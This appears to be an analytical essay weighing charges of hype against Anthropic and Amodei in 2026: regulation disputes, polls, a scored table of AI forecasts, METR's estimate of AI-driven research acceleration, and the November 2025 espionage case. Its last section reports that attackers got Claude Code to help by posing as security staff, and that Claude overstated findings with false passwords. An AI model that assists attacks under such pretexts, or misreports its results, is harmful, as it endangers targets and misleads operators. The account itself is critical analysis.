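In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker, who manages Atreides Management, appeared on All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". He took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

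Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. Sasha de Marigny, its chief brand and communications officer, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Sholto Douglas, another employee, called it "completely false". Baker thanked Douglas "for setting the record straight", but added that several very serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it fit Amodei's public messaging.

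That is a poor reason to believe a quotation, since a false rumour about a famous person spreads best when it fits what people already think of him. Baker named nobody who had heard the remark. On the other hand, Anthropic's employees can't have been present for all of Amodei's conversations. Sacks pointed out that Amodei's long reply to Baker never mentions the remark, which he "could easily deny if it were inaccurate". This is a fair point, particularly as Amodei had personally denied Huang's similar claim a year earlier, but his silence is weak evidence that he said it, because his staff had already issued a denial. The reported words are also a prediction, which someone could make with dread.

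Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund to police their industry under government supervision. Amodei supported the idea. Sacks attacked it as a "DMV for AI", referring to the department of motor vehicles, the state office where Americans get driving licences, which is famous for its queues.

In the version Freedom Bunker quotes, Sacks argues that the label "self-regulatory" would disguise government control, because the body would report to the government and would test and approve models before release. He says models would wait in line and the United States would slow down "horribly". The agencies that approve medicines and aircraft take years, he says, so "China's gonna win if we do this."

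Delay is a real danger, but Sacks's comparison with drug approval is weak. Approving a drug takes years largely because researchers must wait to see how patients fare. Testers can put many questions to a model at once, so the wait would depend mainly on how many testers the body had and whether the law gave them a deadline. A body with too few staff and no deadline could be as slow as Sacks fears.

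Kahn defended the DMV, writing that most people support licensing drivers and checking that cars are safe. He repeated a quip by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and pointed out that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He admitted that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The restaurant example is a good reply to the claim that all regulation destroys competition, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where only a handful of firms can afford to compete in the first place.

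### Amodei's post of 15 August

Amodei rarely uses X, but on 15 August he answered Baker there in a long two-part post. In the first part, he rejected what he called a "false choice" between using regulation to concentrate AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians, and distributing it widely. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to assume regulation means capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a restraint on companies. He thinks both views are too simple and that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules require.

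Amodei argues that fair institutions can spread power out. His analogy is a formal court, which may seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. The analogy works only if AI regulators would behave like good courts, which his opponents doubt. Sacks replied that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), and Stigler would have agreed. Amodei and Sacks could both accept that fair regulators are useful and captured ones harmful, and still disagree about which kind Washington would produce.

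Amodei's answer was stronger on particular proposals. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors, and again cited SB 53's $500 million exemption. SB 1047, the stronger California bill of 2024, had a lower threshold, and he says Anthropic objected to it. He added that the company had asked the government for tougher tests on the most capable models than on the rest, and that its preferred way of pacing AI development would slow only the leaders.

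He also argued that AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to law. Under the scaling laws, more computing power produces better models, so the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips. Open-weight models help a little, he wrote, but people still need chips to run them, so power shifts towards the companies that own the hardware. That conclusion is probably too hasty, because a hospital or a small firm can rent a few chips to run a free model even if it could never afford to train one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) had reported three weeks earlier that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

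Kimi K3 had already forced Amodei to say more about open models than he did in his October 2025 statement. According to Axios, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter against federal restrictions on open-weight AI, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that hadn't. Amodei then wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

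He still thinks powerful open models are risky, for much the same reasons he gave the Senate in 2023. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". It would be odd for him to volunteer this argument if he wanted the ban. He does support other measures that would hinder Chinese developers, including a halt to sales of powerful chips to China, so Anthropic still has a commercial interest in the policies he supports.

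Baker had also said that Amodei had "lost the argument" over regulation. Amodei disagreed and wrote that he was very supportive of the Trump administration's reported approach, which he described as testing frontier models before release and testing open-weight models once they got close to the frontier. He noted that six months earlier, most of the industry had been pushing for federal preemption of all state regulation, with no prospect of federal rules. However, Benzinga cites reports from earlier that month that the White House had told the big AI companies it would exempt open-weight models from testing. If those reports were right, Amodei had won only part of the argument he claimed to have won.

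### Whether Amodei turned the public against AI

Baker's other complaint was that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI, and data centres in particular. Surveys can test part of this, since his warnings can't have caused any change in opinion that came before them.

The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021, 37 per cent said they were more concerned, and in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 per cent did. The figure rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was 50 per cent in June 2025.

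The big rise in concern came well before Amodei's best-known warning, in late May 2025, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and before his long essay on the dangers the following January. In 2023 he did testify to the Senate and, with hundreds of others, sign a one-sentence warning that AI could cause extinction. But few Americans had heard of him then, and they had just had their first experience of ChatGPT. The figures also show no jump after the jobs warning, although Pew ran its June survey only about two weeks later, which may be too soon to see one.

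Public opinion on data centres fits Baker's story better. Fortune (2026) reports that Gallup, Heatmap and Echelon Insights all found a shift in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition for the first time. Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology* weeks earlier.

Two events that happen close together may still be unrelated. People can oppose a data centre over electricity bills or noise without having any view about superintelligence. Many other things happened that winter, including Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Fortune's article on why Coxon's resignation attracted so much attention in September suggests that influence may run in the opposite direction. Hinton had no public backlash to draw on when he left Google to warn about AI in 2023, but one had developed by 2026, so warnings found a larger audience.

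National survey trends can't separate Amodei's influence from that of layoffs, power bills or the many other people who were warning about AI. A pollster could test his influence by showing his warnings to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves, or by questioning the same people before and after a famous interview. Baker cited no such study. The surveys make it very unlikely that Amodei started the public's worry about AI, but they don't show whether he made it worse in 2026.

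Amodei made a similar claim without citing any surveys. In the second part of his post, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, he agreed that the public has a negative view of AI and called it a big problem, but he doesn't think that view is "primarily" the result of warnings by him or any other AI leader. He thinks ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and suspect that these institutions are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

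This is plausible, but it is in slight tension with the rest of Anthropic's position. Amodei wrote his January essay to jar people, and Clark has said that public alarm gives politicians "air cover". The company's leaders plainly hope that their warnings change minds. They can consistently say that they have had only a small effect on the public's mood, but they can't consistently deny trying to affect it.

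### The trust problem

Amodei also conceded that one complaint about the industry is much fairer than the others, and that it applies to his own company too. AI developers have promised the world great benefits and haven't yet produced them, a failure he called "totally on us". He wrote that a glossy advertising campaign wouldn't help, because the claim that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché that most people think is deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

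Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI who says she disagrees with Amodei on most things, called this "spot on". She added that smarter models won't lead straight to cures, because much of the necessary data and infrastructure doesn't exist yet. If the cures depend on laboratories and data that AI companies don't control, Amodei may wait a long time for the achievement that is supposed to win back trust. Even then, people who fear for their jobs or their privacy might not trust AI companies.

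Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argued that talking about safety so much is a mistake because it breeds distrust, as airlines found out. But airlines can keep quiet because their passengers can rely on decades of accident records and a regulator, and nobody has anything similar for frontier AI. If an airline's chief executive privately thought there was a serious chance of a crash, most passengers would want him to say so.

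This is roughly Amodei's view. He promised to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments, and to be honest about the risks in the meantime. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that honesty harms public trust no more than ignoring risks that people "instinctively understand are real". He gave no evidence for that prediction, but he also said that honesty was right on the merits, which doesn't depend on that prediction.

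He was less convincing on tone. He denied that his messaging had been "disproportionately negative" and said it had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* adds that he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* because he thought the industry wasn't painting an inspiring enough picture. He blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier than he is. Clips do have that effect, but *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in 2024, explains why he had said little about the benefits until then, so the balance he describes can't go back much before that.

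Amodei's message about jobs has also become more optimistic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him in May as changing the narrative, and Ma says he now calls AI a multiplier of output. Ma notes that Altman's message changed in a similar way while both companies were moving towards stock market listings. The change could reflect a better understanding of the labour market, a wish to reassure investors, or both. The timing is a reason to look closely at Amodei's arguments on jobs, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

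### Charges that Anthropic hasn't met

Anthropic best answers the charges that a document can disprove. Anyone can read the exemption for small companies in SB 53. Amodei's claim that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models is also easy to test, because a single earlier proposal for such a ban would refute it. The Senate clip that LeCun attacked contains no such proposal.

When critics question Anthropic's motives, the company can do little more than assert its good intentions. Amodei says he never aimed to protect American firms from competition. He may be telling the truth, but readers have only his word for it. His critics have no better evidence for saying the opposite.

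Anthropic has said much less about whether its leaders' forecasts go beyond the evidence. Amodei's October 2025 statement didn't defend any date or any probability of disaster, and the exchange with Baker was about tone, regulation and trust. Amodei's claim of balance doesn't settle this, because a person can exaggerate the dangers and the benefits equally. Marcus thinks Amodei exaggerates both, and is at least as annoyed by the promise of doubled lifespans as by the talk of doom.

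He also hasn't answered RedState's objection that the exemptions end just as a challenger becomes a threat. He replied to Baker that his proposals help challengers, but the revenue exemption helps only those that are still small.

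## Whether the forecasts came true

The dated forecasts that Anthropic's leaders and their critics have made are the easiest part of the dispute to check. Once the date has passed, readers can judge a forecast largely without knowing what the speaker believed or stood to gain.

The main dated forecasts from both sides stood as follows in December 2026. A forecast counts as late if the event happened after its date, and as missed if the date passed and the event still hasn't happened.

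| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What had happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Within two or three years, a substantial risk of AI helping many more people carry out biological attacks, unless safeguards improve | July 2026 | Developers added safeguards | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "as early as 2026", or "much longer" | None | AI research still needed human direction in October 2026 | Too vague to score |
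| Amodei, October 2024 | Major advances in medicine within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | The clock hasn't started | Not yet due |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Not there by October 2026 | Not yet due |
| Clark, early 2025 | "in late 2026, or early 2027, powerful AI systems will be built" | Early 2027 | Not there by October 2026 | Not yet due |
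| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Nowhere near it across the industry; roughly there at Anthropic some months later | Missed for all code, late for Anthropic's |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing "essentially all" code in twelve months | March 2026 | Over 80 per cent at Anthropic in May 2026 | Missed |
| LeCun, March 2025 | "absolutely no way" to human-level AI within two years | March 2027 | It hasn't come | Not yet due |
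| Marcus, early 2025 | AI unlikely to do "Nobel-caliber work" on its own in the next few years | No exact date | AI mostly assists researchers | Not yet due |
| Marcus, for 2025 | Seventeen "high confidence" predictions | End of 2025 | Sixteen right, by his count | Met, by his count |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Open | Not yet due |
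| Marcus, for 2026 | "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)" | End of 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Marcus, for 2026 | Work on world models and similar approaches "will escalate" | End of 2026 | LeCun's company raised over $1 billion for world models | Met |
| Marcus, for 2026 | 2025 will be known as "the year of the peak bubble" | None | Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent above their offer price in November 2026 | Too vague to score |
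| Marcus, for 2026 | AI an issue in the midterm elections for the first time | November 2026 | Public concern grew and politicians took sides | Met |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | None | Open | Too vague to score |
| LeCun, spring 2026 | In five years at best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path | 2031 | Open | Not yet due |
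| Sacks, August 2026 | "China's gonna win if we do this", about a federal testing body | None | No such body exists | Too vague to score |

Of the forecasts by Anthropic's leaders, only the two about code combine a number with a deadline that has passed. Most of the others are still open, and Amodei worded the rest so loosely that no outcome could count against them. For example, he warned the Senate in 2023 of a substantial risk of biological attacks if nobody improved the safeguards. If three years pass without such an attack, the safeguards may have worked, he may have overestimated the risk, or the world may have been lucky.

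### "As early as 2026"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* treated this as an admission that he had no clear timeline, which seems right. He gave an earliest date but no latest date or probability, so the forecast could come true, but it wouldn't be refuted if powerful AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2026, or even 2036.

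In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Dario Amodei made a bolder forecast than he had three months earlier, naming 2026 or 2027 as the most likely time for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. Lockwood records the date in a list of such forecasts on his website. Clark was firmer still. Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, quotes him telling Politico that Anthropic had a "notion" that powerful AI systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. "Notion" is a hedge, but the forecast is still specific enough to be proved wrong, and it should be clear by the summer of 2027 whether it was.

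In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further out, and presented this as a repetition of what he had said in 2024. But his earliest date had moved from some point in 2026, which he gave in October 2024, to early 2027. A slip of up to a year in fifteen months is forgivable in a forecast, but someone who read only the newer essay wouldn't notice it.

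Powerful AI, in Amodei's sense, needs both superior intelligence and the ability to work alone. AI has come much closer to the first than sceptics expected, at least in mathematics and programming, but working alone is still the obstacle. The nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model. Model training is the field that Anthropic's staff know best and have the most reason to automate. If the company's AI still needs people there, it is very unlikely to be able to work alone in biology, where it would also need a laboratory.

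Marcus predicted something close to this in early 2025. He expected AI to be useful to future Nobel laureates, as databases and calculators had been, but highly doubted that it would conceive of and carry out Nobel-quality work on its own in the next few years. He pointed out that human scientists still chose the goals in even the best projects. That was still true at Anthropic in October 2026, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

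Marcus wrote that Amodei had "promised us" powerful AI as early as 2026, when Amodei had said only that it was possible. Lockwood, who has no obvious quarrel with Amodei, wrote that he "expects" superintelligence as early as 2026, which is also stronger than what Amodei had said in 2024. Fortune (2026) kept the hedge when it covered the January essay, reporting that powerful AI "may" arrive in as little as one to two years. Critics who drop the hedge are unfair to Amodei, but he isn't blameless, because an early date attracts attention that a range of ten or twenty years would not, and the hedge protects him when the date passes.

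### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his most testable forecast in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether the forecast came true depends heavily on both.

If Amodei meant all the code that anyone writes, he was badly wrong. The Glittering Eye's *Why Was He Wrong?*, a blog post from September 2025, quotes the magazine Futurism, which checked the forecast exactly six months after he made it. Futurism reported a consensus that there was "essentially zero chance" that AI was writing 90 per cent of code, though it acknowledged that the share is hard to measure. It also misreported the forecast, saying AI would write "essentially all" code within three months when Amodei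 had said twelve.

Amodei's forecast was much closer if he meant the code that Anthropic's engineers merge into the company's own software. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of it in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Readers of Futurism's verdict would not have expected so large a change in about fifteen months. It still isn't clear when, or whether, the company reached 90 per cent. A reader who commented under the blog post recalled that Amodei had recently put the share at 70 to 90 per cent. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. The May figure could easily be lower than January's, so the figures probably measure different things, and outsiders can't check any of them.

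The same reader suggested two reasons why an AI company's experience might differ from everyone else's. He thought the software used to develop language models is much simpler than the software behind Google's search engine or the Linux operating system, and that engineers at AI companies can let a model work for hours, while ordinary customers face a limit of perhaps 20 minutes. If he was right, Amodei may have assumed that what he saw at Anthropic was true of the whole industry.

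Amodei's forecast is hardest to defend if it is read as a claim about useful output, which he didn't make but many listeners must have had in mind. AI could write a large share of the code while useful output rose only a little. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that engineer still types as many lines as before, Claude writes seven lines in every eight, or 87.5 per cent, without saving the engineer any typing. The extra lines may or may not be worth having, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality.

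Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. The gain must be less than eightfold, because writing code is only part of the job. He assumed that the new code was as good as code written before 2025, and no wordier. With these assumptions, he applied several standard economic models, and all of them gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. But others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic's own caveat gives reason to doubt his assumption about quality.

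Evidence from outside the AI companies is more sobering. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. Writing code faster does little to help people decide what to build, check that it works or fix it when it doesn't. A year earlier, Futurism had cited research in which developers spent less time coding but lost the time saved to writing prompts, waiting and reviewing what the AI produced. METR (2026) reported that AI tools from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down and that newer ones appeared to speed them up, though it no longer considered its method of testing this reliable.

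Of all the forecasts by Anthropic's leaders, Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code within six months comes closest to hype. Weeks earlier, AI's share of the code at Anthropic had been in the low single digits, so the company had little basis for predicting 90 per cent even for itself, and still less for the whole industry. Anthropic sells AI that writes code, so it stood to gain if people believed the forecast. Amodei was right about the direction, and at his own company he was off by only months, but it is fair to judge the forecast by the deadline he gave.

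### The sceptics' record

Unlike most people on either side, Marcus publishes numbered predictions each year and reviews them afterwards. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. AGI didn't arrive, though Elon Musk and others had predicted it would. AI agents remained unreliable, and he judged GPT-5 underwhelming.

Some of these calls were easier than they look. If AGI were certain to arrive in one of the next ten years, with each year equally likely, someone who said "not this year" every January would be right nine times and wrong once, in the year that mattered. Other entries in his summary, such as "the economics look dubious", are opinions, and it is hard to say what would have proved them wrong.

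Forecasters who score their own predictions may also be too generous. Luu notes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often cite an accuracy rate of 86 per cent, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7 per cent. There is no reason to think Marcus's count is nearly as generous, but an independent scorer would probably have marked several of the seventeen as too vague.

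Marcus's predictions for 2026 that can be scored did fairly well. Work on world models grew and AI became an issue in the midterm elections. His prediction about the financial bubble did worse. He wrote that 2025 would be known as the peak and as the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence, but The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's shares had risen 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day. Like Amodei, Marcus had qualified his prediction, adding that valuations might rise before they fell, so he can still say that the fall is coming.

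On AGI, Marcus wrote around the end of 2025 that he doubted many people would publicly disagree with "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", but a year later plenty did. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, expected a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Marcus may still turn out to be right. To his credit, he had also predicted that his 2026 predictions would do less well than his 2025 ones.

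LeCun's denial covers the period up to March 2027 and seems likely to prove correct, since METR's findings suggest that AI in October 2026 was still far from human-level intelligence. Being right would be a modest achievement, for the same reason as with Marcus's annual "not this year". Sacks's statement about China is harder to judge because it depends on a testing body that doesn't exist and gives no date by which China would win.

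Sceptics can be as wrong as enthusiasts. Luu examined claims by Ed Zitron, probably the most widely cited critic of the AI business. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron said that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the large technology firms were pushing AI because they had run out of ways to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22 per cent in 2025, to $201 billion. Zitron also said in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu, who says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies, found Zitron's reasoning as faulty as his predictions.

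### How fast the models are improving

Since few of the forecasts are due yet, the general trend is the best evidence of whether AI is developing as Amodei and Clark predicted. METR publishes the best-known measure of that trend, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work by itself.

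Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. At 80 per cent, its horizon was 27 minutes, no better than that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In his January essay, Amodei cited the longer figure, rounded down to about four hours, as evidence of how far AI had come since 2024. He described the measure accurately and mentioned the 50 per cent reliability, but the 27-minute figure would matter more to an employer who wanted to hand over work without checking it.

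The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks and found that time horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the older set. Over a year, time horizons would grow about seventeenfold at the first rate and about tenfold at the second, so a forecaster who extends the two curves for a few years will get very different dates.

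The new tasks then became too easy as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a forecaster, gives the range for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The other five were too few to measure its ability precisely. Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artefact. It added that METR's tasks, unlike much human work, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

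Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results, some with steady growth and some with accelerating growth, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

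The most important evidence is METR's report of 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but wrote that it would not be surprised if the true multiple was nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence for the estimate is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR drew one line through the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another through the scores since, and the second was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

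METR ruled out computing power as the cause of the current acceleration and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of it, though it called that number very uncertain. People still direct the work, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, quotes a researcher who said that his colleagues were finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what worked. Staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave this little weight, because the ratings came from quick polls on the company's chat system and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

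There are good reasons to be cautious. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he found progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself said its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, which could mean it was partly catching up. However, METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and almost every version still gave a speed-up of about two times. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on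 the result, but was convinced after checking it against public data.

Readers can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says this hidden evidence made it more confident in its estimate, but also that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. His reason is plausible, but a company with trade secrets would give it whether or not it was the real one.

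### What Anthropic had said about its own pace

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which also lists a recent change to this threshold, placed the company below it. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it still reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

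A speed-up of at least 1.5 but less than 2 falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the two accounts are compatible. They also cover different models. Anthropic's August report covered those it had by mid-July, whereas METR's estimate for October included models that finished training between August and October and that the public has never used. Adding the newest models raised the benchmark estimate from 1.7, the figure in the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the only change was one jump at Mythos.

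But there is disagreement about July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

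In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic cited was of little use as evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since conceded the point. In a later filing for its stock market listing, the company says it has crossed its own line, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and is evaluating the implications.

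This episode doesn't fit the charge of hype very well. A company trying to impress investors or frighten lawmakers in August could have rounded 1.97 up to two and announced that its AI had doubled the speed of research. Anthropic gave the less exciting version, and an outside group said it had been too modest. Anthropic had a reason to be modest, since crossing the line would bring expensive obligations and awkward questions. Its statement is therefore weak evidence of honesty, but good evidence that it doesn't always choose the more alarming claim about AI.

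### Late or wrong

People who collect bad predictions tend to choose ones that were too bold. Marcus's hall of fame of bad predictions begins with Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and Musk, who said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Both belong there. But Marcus marks Hinton wrong because, as far as he knows, no radiologist has been replaced, and Hinton's prediction was about performance. AI could read scans better than radiologists for years before any hospital dismissed a radiologist.

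Forecasts that underestimate AI progress are common but rarely get much attention. The forecaster who underestimated Opus 4.6 put the word "again" in the essay's title to acknowledge having done so before, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. A list of failed forecasts that omits these cases will make it seem that AI forecasts err only by exaggerating.

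How a forecast fails also matters. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in the 1960s that India could not possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980. Indian food production then soared. Ehrlich was wrong about what was happening, so a later deadline would not have made him right. Other forecasters are right about what is happening but wrong about how long it will take. The futurists Luu studied often claimed to be in this group. They would say they had been right when perhaps a quarter of what they predicted had happened, and had taken two to twenty times as long as they said. Kurzweil predicted unlimited lifespans by 2011, and a forecaster can always choose a new date when such a date passes.

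So far Amodei's forecast about code looks late rather than wrong, at least at his own company, and it is too early to say whether his forecast about powerful AI is late or wrong. METR's findings count in his favour, because progress would be unlikely to speed up as his deadline approached if he were wrong about what is happening. If in 2028 he still puts powerful AI at least one or two years away, and progress is no faster than it is now, it will be much harder to accept that he was only late. A delay also matters more to some listeners than to others. A government deciding whether to prepare for powerful AI would do much the same whether it expected it in 2027 or 2030, but a student who gave up learning to program in March 2025, expecting AI to write nearly all code within a year, has a real grievance.

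Sceptics can also be right about the date for the wrong reason. LeCun says human-level AI won't come by March 2027 because language models can't lead to it. If it arrived in 2029, built on language models that had helped to design their successors, LeCun would have been right about the date and Amodei wrong, but Amodei would have been right that language models could lead to human-level AI.

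## Whether particular danger announcements were inflated

When Anthropic announces that a model has already done something dangerous, outsiders may be able to test the claim within weeks, whereas a forecast about 2027 cannot be settled until 2027. Some of the announcements that critics most often call marketing have been much easier to test than others.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

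Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the cyberattack that provoked LeCun in November 2025. The company wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's investigators confirmed that the group had got into "a handful" of them. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. Anthropic noticed in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned targets and contacted the authorities.

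Anthropic's claim about the attack's autonomy made the news. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". By its own account, people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. The two descriptions are compatible, because people can do very little of the work and still make most of the important decisions, but "largely executed without human intervention" is a poor summary of them.

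The percentage is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say exactly what it is a percentage of, only that it looked at the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. In one example, Claude works for one to four hours and a person then spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The human share there is between 1 and 14 per cent if measured by time. It would be close to zero if measured by requests, because the model made thousands of them, and most of the total if measured by important decisions. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code had the same weakness.

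Other parts of the document are less dramatic than its title. Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. A company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to include these details.

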